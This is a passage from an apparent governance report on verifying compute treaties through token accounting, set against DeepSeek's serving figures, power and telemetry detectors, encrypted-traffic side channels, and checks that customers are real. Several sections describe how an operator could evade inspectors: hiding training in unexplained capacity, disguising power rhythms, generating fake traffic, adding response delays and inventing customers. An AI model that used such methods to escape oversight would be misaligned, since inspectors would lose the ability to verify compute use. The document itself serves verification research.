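The disclosure also shows why income is a poor substitute for a token count. If DeepSeek had charged its R1 price for every token, it would have earned $562,027 that day, more than six times what it would have cost to rent the chips at $2 per hour each ($87,072). Its real income was much lower, because the website and app were free, its V3 model was cheaper, and it offered a discount at night.

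DeepSeek also said that it ran the service on all of its servers during the day and moved some of them to research and training at night, when demand fell. The service used 278 servers at its peak and 226.75 on average, a difference of about 51 servers, or 410 chips. If a declaration had listed all 278 as serving customers around the clock, a calculation using DeepSeek's own speeds would have left 18% of the cluster unexplained.

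DeepSeek was open about taking some of its servers off customer traffic at night, and no agreement forbade it. Under a treaty that restricted training, an operator with the same routine would have to declare its night-time work separately. An inspector could tell from the token count that part of the cluster had stopped serving customers, but would need other evidence to learn whether those servers were idle, running small experiments or training a large model.

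### The same day at a benchmark's speed

To check DeepSeek's figures, an inspector needs a speed measured by someone else. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (SGLang Team, 2025) reports one. The team, which develops SGLang, a free program for running language models, tested DeepSeek-V3 on 12 servers with eight H100 chips each. With inputs of 2,000 tokens, each server could read 52,300 tokens per second or write 22,300.

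The benchmark did not use cached input, so it should be compared with the 266 billion input tokens that DeepSeek's servers had to process from scratch. At the SGLang Team's speeds, this input would need about 59 servers and the output about 87, for a total of 146. DeepSeek used an average of 227. The benchmark therefore leaves 36% of the computing unexplained, or about 650 chips, even though nobody suspects the service of hiding anything.

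The result depends heavily on which measured speeds the inspector uses. The SGLang Team also ran a test with inputs of about 4,000 tokens, part of which it simulated, and compared its results with speeds that DeepSeek had recorded when testing its own software:

| Source of the speeds | New input tokens per second per server | Output tokens per second per server | Servers needed | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
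| DeepSeek's average for the day | 32,206 | 14,800 | 227 | 0% |
| SGLang Team, 2,000-token inputs | 52,300 | 22,300 | 146 | 36% |
| SGLang Team, about 4,000-token inputs | 50,302 | 17,373 | 173 | 24% |
| DeepSeek's own software test | 62,713 | 18,598 | 154 | 32% |

DeepSeek processed new input almost twice as fast in its own test as in its public service. Even if inspectors had accepted its engineers' measurements, about a third of its servers' time would have remained unexplained. Differences between two companies' software therefore explain at most part of the gap.

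Speeds also go out of date quickly. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite measurements by the research firm SemiAnalysis showing DeepSeek-R1 processing up to about 10,000 tokens per second per chip on 2026 hardware. The measurements do not separate input from output tokens, but the top speed is more than five times the 1,850 output tokens per second that DeepSeek averaged per chip in 2025. An inspector who kept using 2025 speeds after an operator upgraded its chips and software could conclude that the service needed several times as much computing as it really did.

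### Innocent reasons for a large gap

Long conversations explain part of the difference. To write each new token, a model reads stored information about all the preceding text, so each token takes more computing when that text is longer. At DeepSeek, the preceding text averaged 4,989 tokens, about two and a half times the length of the inputs in the SGLang Team's faster test. Using inputs of about 4,000 tokens reduces the unexplained part from 36% to 24%.

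Customers also want quick answers, and answering faster makes a service less efficient. The SGLang Team aimed for high total output, so its users would have waited two to five seconds for the first token and then received about ten tokens per second. DeepSeek's users received 20 to 22 per second, so DeepSeek may have given up some efficiency to serve each of them faster. Baker and colleagues suggest checking from the customers' side that a service is as fast as the operator says.

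Uneven demand inside the model can also slow it down. DeepSeek-V3 contains many specialised parts, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. If many requests need the same expert at the same time, some chips become overloaded while others wait. The SGLang Team found that load-balancing software made input processing 1.49 times as fast and output generation 2.54 times as fast. But the team had arranged the experts to suit its test data, and a public service can't know in advance what its customers will ask.

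A benchmark keeps its servers fully loaded, whereas a real service keeps some capacity free for sudden demand and must handle breakdowns. The SGLang Team also tested each stage as if the other had unlimited resources. It used H100 chips, while DeepSeek used H800s, a version for the Chinese market with slower links between chips.

An inspector could remove some of these differences by measuring the declared model on the operator's own chips, using inputs of typical length and generating answers at the speed customers receive them. Baker and colleagues propose assuming the best efficiency that operators can achieve in practice instead of a theoretical maximum. They also suggest helping less efficient operators reach that standard through technical assistance, perhaps with compensation.

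These measures would probably reduce the gap considerably but seem unlikely to eliminate it. Real demand changes from hour to hour, and software updates can change how much computing each token takes overnight. The operator also controls how efficiently the service runs while the inspectors are measuring it. If inspectors accept the operator's speeds, the traffic will almost automatically account for the computing, but if they insist on the speeds of the best benchmark, a third of an honest service's computing may appear unaccounted for.

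### Why a few percent matters

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second (about that of an H100), and a training run achieves 40% of that peak. If 5% of the cluster is unexplained, 5,000 chips are available for other work. They could do 2 × 10^18 operations per second, or about 6 × 10^25 in a year.

That is enough to train about 20 models the size of DeepSeek-V3, at the 3 × 10^24 operations per model given in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The 5,000 chips would not reach 10^26 operations within the year. A US executive order required developers to report training runs at that level from October 2023 until the order was withdrawn in January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). But if a third of the cluster were unexplained, as in the comparison with DeepSeek, the spare chips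 would pass 10^26 operations in about three months.

To rule out a single training run at the draft's limit of 10^24 operations over a year, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.08% of the cluster's computing. Nothing in the DeepSeek example suggests that token accounting could be that accurate. For a cluster of 1,000 chips, the margin would be about 8%, which is more realistic but still much smaller than the gaps in the table. Token accounting therefore seems better suited to small clusters, or to agreements that restrict only very large training runs.

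These figures are upper limits because they assume that an operator could use all the unexplained time efficiently. Some of that time might be short pauses spread across thousands of busy chips. Such pauses are less useful than 5,000 free chips, but they still have some use. In the supply-current experiment described below, Kimpson ran training and inference as separate programs on one chip, and the training used capacity that the inference left spare.

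### Physical evidence about the unexplained part

Inspectors cannot tell from token accounting what the unexplained chips are doing, so they would want to compare it with measurements of the machines themselves, such as the traffic between them. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiments, ordinary training sent two to three gigabytes per second between two machines, while text inference averaged about ten kilobytes per second.

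In another test, DiLoCo, a training method in which machines work separately and share their results only occasionally, reduced total traffic from over ten terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. But each exchange still caused a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, far above the proposed limit of one megabyte per second.

This is encouraging, but the prototype ran as software on machines the operator controls, and the paper calls it trivially easy to fool. A secure version would need separate hardware. The paper also warns that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by generating and scoring many answers, consists largely of inference.

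#### Electricity use

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found in tests on A100 chips that the energy needed for one operation varies too much for a power meter to directly check the total amount of computing. That energy depends on the numerical format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls.

Even when inspectors can confirm the numerical format of the declared work, they could miss hidden computing if they measure only the chip's total energy use. In the theoretical worst case, the hidden work could equal 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared format, which is possible because the hidden work might use a faster format. In a practical test, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity without increasing its total energy use.

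The worst case falls to 5.9% under a series of strict assumptions, including that inspectors can observe the chip's clock speed, which no method can yet do securely. The result applies only to individual chips of one type, and the researchers do not offer a version for a whole data centre. Even 5.9% is slightly larger than the 5% margin in the example above, so total energy seems unlikely to settle a dispute over a gap of that size.

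The pattern of electricity use over time is more informative than the total. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls, usually about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that tracks this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. The detector needs only one meter for the whole facility, with at least two readings per second.

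In simulations, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The most effective disguise tested hid the training in 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the detector still caught 87% of runs disguised this way. In a small test, training with this disguise needed 93% more computing to reach the same result.

The detector kept working when training accounted for as little as 20% of the simulated load. An unexplained third of a cluster would be within that range, but 5% would not. The researchers had no measurements from a real data centre, and they warn that other regular activity, including some kinds of inference, could cause false alarms. A large battery between the chips and the meter could also smooth the rhythm, so inspectors might need a second meter on the chips' side of the battery.

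#### Current and telemetry from individual chips

Kimpson (November 2026) studied the supply current of a single H200 chip in much more detail, using a probe around its power cable to record 23.4 hours of idle time, inference and training. Kimpson used recordings of the declared work to teach a program what normal activity looked like, without showing it any examples of training. This program achieved the 99.9% detection rate mentioned earlier, which held for training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways.

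When Kimpson ran the program as a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The method would be a good way to examine spare capacity, because it can detect training on a chip that is also serving customers. But the experiment was small, and the method depends on an honest and complete recording of the declared work. If an operator trains a model while inspectors make that recording, the monitor may later miss the same activity without warning.

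Rahman and Tajdari used telemetry, the readings that chips already report about their power, temperature, memory and activity. They collected it once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy overall, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. A data centre operator could also alter the readings, so the method would need tamper-proof counters, which do not exist yet.

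The classifier wrongly identified other work as training in 3.06% of cases. In an honest service with 100,000 chips, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 chips at any given moment, compared with the 5,000 chips that make up the 5% margin in the example. Inspectors could reduce the number of false alarms by watching the same chips for longer, but only if the errors were mostly random. If a particular kind of inference regularly looked like training, chips running it would keep triggering false alarms.

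## Request timing, daily cycles and response delays

The comparison between DeepSeek's tokens and its servers used whole-day totals. The times at which requests arrive and answers go out are also evidence, because people sleep, take weekends off and stop to read what a model has written. An inspector can compare those times with the declaration, but broad daily patterns are fairly easy to imitate, and the finer details often disappear before the traffic reaches a tap.

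### Arrival rates, bursts and delays

The arrival rate is the number of requests that reach a service in a given time. If 3,600 requests arrive in an hour, the average rate is one per second, whether they come at even intervals or in groups of 60 at the start of every minute. Burstiness describes this difference, and researchers usually measure it with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between requests divided by the average gap. Evenly spaced requests score 0, the groups of 60 score about 7.7, and requests from customers who act independently at a steady average rate score about 1.

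The time to first token is the delay between a request and the first piece of the answer. It includes any wait in a queue, the prefill stage and any hidden reasoning. The interval between tokens is the time from one token to the next during decode. This interval averaged a little under 50 milliseconds for DeepSeek's users. Both delays tend to grow when a service is busy, unless the operator adds chips.

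### What production records show

*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.54 billion requests to 12 models on Alibaba's cloud platform. *BurstGPT* (2024), an earlier record from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, has only 5.29 million requests over a similar period.

Three studies from 2026 cover newer kinds of use. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues) examines GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes and tests software. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues) examines a platform for agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly to complete a task. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues) examines a marketplace that sells access to dozens of models worldwide.

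| Record | Service | Requests and period | Change over the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | Alibaba's cloud platform | 3.54 billion, four months | Peak in the afternoon, large drop in the early morning |
| Zhang and colleagues | Global marketplace | 1.48 billion, four months | No pronounced cycle |
| Liu and colleagues | GitHub Copilot, United States only | 761 million, one week | Daytime peak four to five times the baseline |
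| Zheng and colleagues | Agent platform | 11.7 million, two weeks | Weekday nights at 17.6% of the daytime level |

The Copilot and agent-platform figures are samples, so the real services were larger. Copilot's traffic fell at the weekend, but sessions had more model calls, roughly 27 to 33 each compared with 22 to 28 on weekdays.

Burstiness varied by day and by use. Alibaba's largest general model had bursty traffic on Monday and Tuesday and steady traffic on Thursday and Friday. Its role-playing model had no bursts during the day that Xiang and colleagues examined, probably because people typed the messages themselves. The researchers think the general models also receive batches of requests from customers' software.

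A few clients caused much of the variation. A client may be one person or a company whose app serves many people. Over 48 hours, 29 of the 2,412 clients of one small model sent 90% of its requests. On the Tuesday night, a burst in the model's total traffic coincided with a peak from one bursty client. Demand for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was less concentrated, and the top ten of its 25,913 clients sent about half of the requests.

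This concentration gives an inspector a more specific test than a daily average. If an operator declares that one client sends a third of all requests and works in bursts, total traffic should become burstier whenever that client is active. The same peaks should appear in the client's own records.

The number of requests per session also differs between types of use. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) compares public records and lists 1.9 to 4.2 requests per session for chat and one for a service that customers' software calls directly. One eight-month record of coding agents averages 83 requests per session, but a two-hour record averages only 1.6, so coding agents have no single typical number.

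Agents also send most of their requests without waiting for a person. Copilot's agents started 87% of its model calls themselves. *CacheWise* (2026) reports that in traces from users of Claude Code, another programming assistant, a finished tool call (such as a software test) triggered requests 20 times as often as a user did, at the median. Conversations with people have longer pauses. Successive messages to DeepSeek-R1 on Alibaba's platform were typically around 100 seconds apart.

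Operators already keep the records that such comparisons need. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) draws on records of 121 million calls from Microsoft 365 products. These records generally include the time, the model and the input, cached and output token counts. Because the operator writes these logs, an inspector would still have to check them against the hashed traffic.

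### A generator can reproduce the broad pattern

Engineers need realistic traffic to test new systems, but few companies publish complete records, so Xiang and colleagues built a generator that produces each client's requests separately and then combines them. To test it, they gave it real clients and the real total rate, then compared its output with the original traffic over three-hour periods. They calculated the request rate and average request length for every three-second window.

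The generated traffic closely resembled the real traffic on these measures. Traffic from a simpler method that imitated only the overall statistics was much less similar. Its request rate often varied too little, and it largely missed the relationship between rate and length, which arises because a burst from one large client changes the typical request.

In a separate test, the researchers scaled up a set of real conversations without preserving the pauses between messages. The resulting traffic was highly bursty, although the original was fairly steady. An inspector who checked burstiness as well as hourly totals would catch an imitation with this fault.

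A better imitation would probably pass inspection. The generator started with real client data, so its success is weaker evidence that an operator who has never had a large service could do the same. But Alibaba has released the software with simplified client data, and an operator with a real service could use its own records. The study also did not test whether an inspector could tell the real and generated traffic apart. Even so, a believable daily curve with believable bursts seems to be weak evidence that the customers exist.

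Matching real requests takes more work than matching their timing. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) compared about 2.2 million real agent requests with one public trace and four benchmarks. None of the five reproduced the real mix of input and output lengths, and the public trace was the least similar. An operator that copied a published trace might therefore match the daily cycle of real traffic but not its input and output lengths.

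### What encrypted streaming still reveals

Encryption hides the words in an answer but usually not their length. TLS adds a fixed amount to each piece of data, so if every token is sent separately, an observer can work out each token's length in characters. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) used a language model to turn sequences of these lengths back into text. They accurately reconstructed 29% of an AI assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 55%.

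In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tried to identify the topic of a question without recovering any text. They wrote 100 versions of a question asking whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They mixed these with up to 11,716 unrelated questions, recorded the encrypted replies, and trained classifiers on the sizes of the pieces each reply arrived in and the time between them.

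The best classifier scored at least 98% for 13 of the models, on a scale where 100% means perfect separation and guessing gives about 50%. Size was usually a stronger clue than timing. For Mistral Large, size alone scored 100% and timing alone scored 64%. Timing was slightly better than size (83% against 79%) for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent about 18 tokens at a time.

In a projection where only one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering, an observer could still find 20% of those conversations without any false alarms for 17 of the models. The projection extrapolates from a much more balanced test, and real traffic would be messier.

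#### The defences that providers added

Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, responded to the 2024 study by adding a random amount of extra text to each token it streamed. McDonald and Bar Or warned providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixes in place by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. OpenAI and Microsoft used padding similar to Cloudflare's. Other providers declined to act or did not reply.

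Padding hides the exact length of each token but leaves the timing and number of pieces visible. In a test on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, padding reduced the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending tokens in groups also helped, and groups of five removed most of the risk for most models. A third defence, inserting fake packets at random times, typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

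These defences also affect the byte counts in the previous section. Sampling the traffic would correct for random padding. Fake packets are harder to correct for because they add traffic without any tokens. The operator would have to declare them and let the secure facility confirm which packets were fake.

#### How an inspector could use the same signals

An inspector could use the same clues to check which model a service is running. In *LLMs Have Rhythm*, Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025) had six small models repeat identical text on the same chip and found that each had a different pattern of intervals between tokens. Their method also identified models over remote connections and virtual private networks.

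Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open models. Their classifier identified the right model 97.7% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. They also used replies alone to identify which of six types of request a user had made, such as a summary or code, with 67% accuracy. This could provide a rough check on a declared mix of chat and programming.

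Identifying the model would help with token accounting. An operator that claimed to serve a large model while serving a small one could overstate the computing needed for each token and use the difference for training. If the intervals and packet sizes looked like those of the small model, the inspector would have reason to ask for recomputation.

This evidence would have limits. The classifier chose from a known list of models, and its accuracy fell from 93% to 70% in a test with reworded prompts. The researchers also recorded each exchange separately, close to the user, whereas at a data centre's boundary the front end may have combined many customers' answers into a few connections. Inspectors would therefore probably have to collect the data at the front ends or from volunteers and test accounts.

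Software can easily slow an answer, which further weakens response times as evidence. *Mirage* (2026) describes a gateway that delays an entire answer while preserving every gap between its tokens. The gateway is meant to stop attackers from learning what is in a service's cache, but an operator could use the same method to raise the time to first token, and could lengthen the gaps in much the same way. No software setting can make a model stream faster than its chips can run it, so a fast answer disproves a claim that the service is slow. Because an operator hiding spare capacity has a reason to add delays, a slow answer proves very little.

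### Re-timing removes the finest evidence

The hashing gateway destroys some of this information, because it releases packets on a fixed schedule to stop the operator from hiding messages in the gaps between them.

In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, the gateway collects packets for 10 milliseconds at a time. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded median gaps between tokens of about 19 to 52 milliseconds, depending on the model, so this step alone would blur the gaps without removing them completely. The order and number of packets could still carry a message. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest that each connection send a fixed number of packets in every period, in a fixed order. The stream would then look the same whether the model was writing quickly, slowly or not at all.

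Under the stricter version, an observer outside the gateway could still see connections open and close. If each request has its own connection, the opening and closing times show roughly when the request began and ended. A delay of a few hundredths of a second makes no difference to a daily or weekly cycle.

Front ends may instead keep the same connections open all day and share them among many users, which would make the number of connections a poor measure of demand. The inspector could still compare daytime and nighttime demand by having the secure facility count the requests behind a random sample of hashes from each period.

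To measure the intervals between tokens, the inspector needs a record made on the chips' side of the gateway, before the packets enter the schedule, which the published design does not include. The times should stay inside the building with the operator's other records, and only a hash of them should go to the inspector. Otherwise, precise times could carry hidden messages and reveal what customers were asking about, as in the money-laundering experiment.

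The operator's own machines could write false times into that record. An optical splitter on the same line would let an inspector time the traffic independently with a separate clock, but someone would have to ensure that this second device did not leak the times. Fine timing may not be worth this extra equipment, because an operator can easily slow its answers. Hourly patterns need much less protection and will probably be more useful in most inspections.

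### Services without an ordinary daily cycle

#### Overnight batch jobs

Some customers can wait hours for a response. A publisher might upload two million pages at 6 pm for translation by morning, with 1,000 tokens on each page and 1,000 in each translation. At the average speeds DeepSeek reported for its public service, the job would take about 55 server-hours, or five to six servers running for ten hours. At four bytes per token, the upload is only about eight gigabytes.

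The boundary traffic might be only one upload in the evening and one download in the morning. Ordinary timing tests would fail, because there would be no stream of answers and network activity would not match chip activity. Hidden training could look the same from outside.

Token totals are more useful here. The uploaded pages and the translations should both appear in the hashed traffic, and their token counts should fit the server-hours used. The operator could also declare when it started and finished each large job. If it says 1,000 chips were translating for ten hours, the inspector should find about 23 jobs of this size, because one job would account for only a small part of that time.

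#### Agents that work around the clock

Agent traffic can still follow a daily cycle. Copilot's agents started most of its calls, but a person began each piece of work, so traffic followed the working day. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, automated triggers started 36% of tasks, and these were spread much more evenly over 24 hours. Many repeated the same job at intervals of half an hour or less.

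Regular timing is normal for this kind of work. A program that checks a company's sales figures every 30 minutes doesn't pause at midday, and simulated requests sent every 30 minutes would have the same timing. To tell the two apart, the inspector would have to find out who set up the program and who uses its results.

Request counts can be a misleading guide to chip use, as the same platform shows. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6% of the daytime level, but the chips' power use remained at 80% of its two-week peak. Utilisation, a measure of how busy the chips are, fell only from 74.8% to 61.4%. If it had fallen in proportion to requests, it would have dropped to about 13%. An inspector who expected that drop would have been unable to explain the use of nearly half the cluster's capacity.

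There are several possible innocent explanations. The request counts came from a sample, but the chip measurements covered the whole cluster, which may also have been doing other work. Utilisation figures also often count any moment when a chip is active, so a chip handling one request can look almost as busy as one handling many. The inspector would need token counts for the night hours, and perhaps physical measurements of the chips, before drawing a conclusion.

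#### A worldwide service

Customers in different time zones can cancel out each other's cycles. Suppose demand in one market is highest at hour *p* and follows this curve over the day:

demand at hour *t* = 1 + 0.6 × cos(2π(*t* − *p*) / 24)

If a market's daily demand follows a sine curve between 0.4 and 1.6, its peak is four times its low point. If three such markets of equal size peak eight hours apart, their total is 3 at every hour, and the daily cycle disappears. If one of them is twice as large as each of the others, the total varies by only 15% on either side of its average.

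Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of a pronounced cycle on their marketplace to its global customers. They still found a daily pattern in burstiness, with second-to-second fluctuations smallest around midday and largest late at night, when requests were more sporadic. An honest service can therefore have nearly flat hourly totals, although an inspector might still find traces of human schedules in more detailed records.

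A worldwide operator should declare a separate daily range for each region. The inspector could then group the traffic by front-end site and check whether each region's traffic follows its local day and night. An operator could simulate those regional cycles too, but foreign internet providers could compare the declared ranges with when their own subscribers connected to the service.

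## Whether the customers are real and independent

The fourth premise was that the traces come from real outside demand. An operator could invent customers to make internal inference look like a public service, or to make an inflated token count easier to believe. Traffic that follows the right daily cycle in every region shows that requests arrive at human hours, but it doesn't show who sends them, so inspectors have to check the customers as well.

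### What makes a customer independent

A customer is independent only if they freely choose to send requests and have records outside the operator's control. A supplier that sends requests as a favour to the operator fails the first condition, however good its records are. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for their own reasons meets the first condition, but if their only record is the chat history on the operator's servers, their evidence is no better than the operator's.

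Many customers fall somewhere in between. The table lists some of them, roughly from most to least independent.

| Customer | Who decides to send requests | How an inspector could count it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated person or firm | The customer | Independent, if it has its own records |
| Automated agent acting for a person | The person sets the task, and software sends the requests | Independent, if someone other than the operator runs the agent and keeps its logs |
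| Reseller | The reseller's own customers | Independent only as far as inspectors can reach those customers |
| Company funded by the operator | Its managers, perhaps under pressure from their investor | Separately, after a look at the company's own users |
| State agency | The government | Independent of a private operator, but not of one that the same government runs or protects |
| Subsidiary | The operator | As internal inference, unless it passes on requests from outside users |

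Suppose an operator invests $100 million in a start-up, which spends $60 million of it on the operator's service. The demand is real but indirect if the start-up has a million users, but if it has none, the operator is paying for its own service. The contract and the payments would look the same in both cases, so inspectors have to check who uses the start-up's product.

A reseller's customer might honestly report using the operator's model when the reseller had sent the request elsewhere. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, cite evidence that some paid services lie about which model they provide.

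An agent such as a coding assistant can make dozens of model calls from one instruction, and the user may remember only the instruction. Inspectors would need the agent's logs to check the calls, but those logs are not independent if the service's operator also runs the agent.

Inspectors could report what share of the tokens went to each group of customers, instead of giving each customer a simple yes or no. This would show how much of the claimed demand depends on the doubtful cases.

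### Filecoin's problem with self-made demand

Filecoin, a storage network that pays providers in its own currency to store data, has faced a similar problem. Providers must submit daily proofs that they still hold the data, but these proofs do not show that anyone wanted it stored, and the network cannot tell useful data from encrypted zeros. According to Filecoin's *Verified Clients*, a provider can "self-deal" by filling its disks through deals with itself, giving up customer payments but still collecting the network's rewards.

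Filecoin uses human reviewers, called allocators, to vet clients by questioning them about their plans. Allocators give the clients they trust a credit called DataCap to spend on storage. Filecoin's *Verified deals* explains that storage for vetted clients counts ten times as much as other storage. The provider earns ten times the reward, but must put up ten times the collateral and faces penalties ten times as large.

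A false client who gets past the reviewers is therefore very valuable to a provider. Filecoin's *Fil+ December 2025 Monthly Update* (2025) asked allocators to verify that clients were paying for storage, preferably through a payment on a public ledger, with contracts and invoices as a fallback. Filecoin's *Fil+ January 2026 Monthly Update* (2026) extended this by requiring a payment linked to every enterprise client's data from the first quarter of 2026.

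Vetting is also slow and expensive. Filecoin cites the overhead of reviews and approvals as a reason for FIP-0118, a draft proposal to change the system. According to Filecoin TLDR's *Filecoin Network 2026 Overview Update*, the proposal would replace human vetting with paid usage as the sign of demand. Payments are probably harder to fake than stored data, but a provider could still pay itself under another name if the reward exceeded the fees.

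An agreement that lets a cluster keep running because it serves customers also rewards usage. Recomputation has the same limit as Filecoin's storage proof, since it shows that the chips did the work but not that anyone outside needed it. Unlike Filecoin, inspectors can use a secure facility to read a sample of the requests. But a language model can write believable questions, so the text alone would not show who sent them.

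### Contacting a random sample

Inspectors would probably start with the operator's customer list. Know-your-customer rules, which banks follow to prevent money laundering, require a company to establish who its clients are. Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes similar rules for firms that rent out computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators inspect the records these firms keep.

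These proposals mainly guard against dishonest customers. Here the provider is the suspect, so its customer list is part of the claim that inspectors are testing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) notes that providers already collect names, billing addresses, card details and network addresses, but that customers could fake much of this information. A provider could fake it too, and a detailed customer list can be false, as JPMorgan Chase found after it bought the student-aid company Frank.

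Identity checks are also harder for inference than for training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that training customers are usually large and easy to identify, whereas an inference service handles huge numbers of small requests, many of them from programs. Major providers can link requests to an account, but Ansari says this is not the same as a full know-your-customer check.

Inspectors should therefore choose the customers themselves and find their contact details independently, for example in a company register. A reply shows that the customer exists and says it uses the service, but not how much it uses the service or whether someone else told it to.

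#### How many customers to contact

If a share *f* of customers is false, the chance that *n* random draws include at least one of them is:

chance of including a false customer = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

For *f* = 5%, 59 draws give a 95% chance. For the same chance, the inspector needs 299 draws if *f* is 1% and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. These numbers barely change whether the service has ten thousand customers or ten million. Cankaya and colleagues use the same formula for their hashed traffic records, where 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreported 0.1% of them.

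The draws should be weighted by tokens, because a few customers often account for most of the demand. Suppose one false client accounted for 30% of the tokens on the small Alibaba model with 2,412 clients. If every client were equally likely to be drawn, 59 draws would include the false one only 2.4% of the time. With draws weighted by tokens, the sample would almost certainly include it.

The boundary gateway's hashes offer a convenient way to sample customers. Each hash covers an agreed amount of data, so choosing hashes at random is more likely to select customers who send and receive the most data. The operator then has to name the customer behind each chosen hash. Images and other bulky data can skew the sample, and the secure facility can count tokens to correct for this.

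Inspectors may sample a false customer without recognising it. If they recognised only half of the false customers they contacted, they would need 119 draws instead of 59. Some honest customers will also fail the checks because they have moved, have lost their records or do not want to talk to an arms inspector. If 2% of honest customers fail, a sample of 59 from an entirely honest service will include at least one failure about 70% of the time.

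A larger sample makes the difference clearer. With 500 draws, the honest service would produce about 10 failures. A service with 5% false customers, who all fail the check, would produce about 35. Inspectors would first need to learn the normal failure rate, perhaps from services that nobody suspects.

### Matching records in both directions

An operator can overstate a real customer's usage instead of inventing a customer. For example, a firm might use one million tokens a month while the operator attributes 50 million to it. If an inspector called, the firm would truthfully confirm that it was a customer. To catch the exaggeration, the inspector has to compare the firm's records with the traffic attributed to it.

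The inspector picks a hash from the boundary record, learns which customer supposedly sent the request, and asks that customer for a matching entry. This catches requests the customer never made. The inspector also picks a request from the customer's records and looks for it in the hashed traffic. If the request is missing, another data centre may have done the work, or the building may have a connection the gateway does not cover.

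Business customers are the easiest to check. Ansari found that the major providers return token counts with each answer, including separate figures for cached input and hidden reasoning. A customer's software can save these counts and add them up at the end of the month. The operator produces the counts, but the customer can check the visible text for itself.

People who use a chatbot's website are harder to check, because the operator usually stores their history. Volunteers could install software that keeps its own record, though they would not be a random sample. Inspectors may also have to act quickly. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for no logs to be kept.

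#### Keeping the contents private

Hashes would let inspectors compare the two records without reading them:

1. The customer's software adds a random number to each request, computes a hash of the two together and keeps it. The operator stores the same random number with the request.
2. When the inspector challenges a boundary hash, the secure facility finds the individual request in the data behind it and computes the customer's version of the hash.
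3. The inspector asks the customer whether that hash is in its records, and at what time.

The inspector never sees the question or the answer. The random number stops anyone from working out a short question by hashing likely guesses. A service often adds its own instructions to a request before passing it to the model, so the facility would have to hash only the part that the customer wrote.

The inspector would still learn the names of the customers in the sample, which a law firm or a foreign ministry might dislike. To protect the other customers, the operator could submit the customer list as hashes too, and reveal only the names the inspector draws.

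Lin and Zhang propose a similar system for a market in which strangers run AI models on their own graphics cards. Before each job, the dispatcher signs a statement of the model, the price and a hash of the input, and the customer and the card's owner each keep a copy. After the job, the dispatcher and the owner both sign a receipt. The system chooses which jobs to audit using a random number published only after the deadline for logging receipts, so the owner cannot know in advance which jobs will be audited and run only those honestly.

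Inspectors could also draw their sample only after the operator has submitted its records. But the system is designed to catch machine owners who cheat on the computing. Anyone can create new identities in it, so an operator could control both the customer's identity and the machine's, and produce perfect receipts.

### Payments and public figures

A bank record shows that a payment was made but not where the payer got the money, so inspectors would also have to look for investments, loans or rebates from the provider to the payer. Tax records can help because another government may hold them. In the European Union, for example, a business that buys a service from abroad usually reports the purchase on its own VAT return.

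Audited accounts give a sales total that inspectors can compare with the traffic. If a company reports $9 million in monthly sales at an average of $3 per million tokens, it should have sold about three trillion tokens that month. Accounting rules also generally require companies to disclose dealings with related parties, which may reveal that a large customer belongs to the operator. But accounts usually cover a whole company over a quarter or a year, and rarely show which cluster did the work. They also leave out free users, such as those of DeepSeek's website and app.

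App installs provide a rough check on services with many free users. Suppose an operator claims to generate 168 billion tokens a day, the same as DeepSeek, and says nearly all of them go to users of its phone app. At 500 tokens per answer, that is 336 million answers a day. If app stores show only two million installs, each user would have to receive 168 answers a day on average, which is hard to believe. A high install count would prove much less, because people install apps they never use and operators can pay for downloads.

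### Buying the service

Inspectors can also become customers. This gives them complete records for at least some requests, and they can check whether those requests reach the cluster they are inspecting.

The provider's own records may not be enough to establish whether the customers are real and independent. Ansari found that they show the region where a service accepted or routed a request, but not which hardware answered it. Anthropic, for instance, offered a choice between "us" and "global" processing. To find out which hardware answered, an inspector would need to put a unique phrase in each request and have the secure facility look for it in the cluster's hashed traffic.

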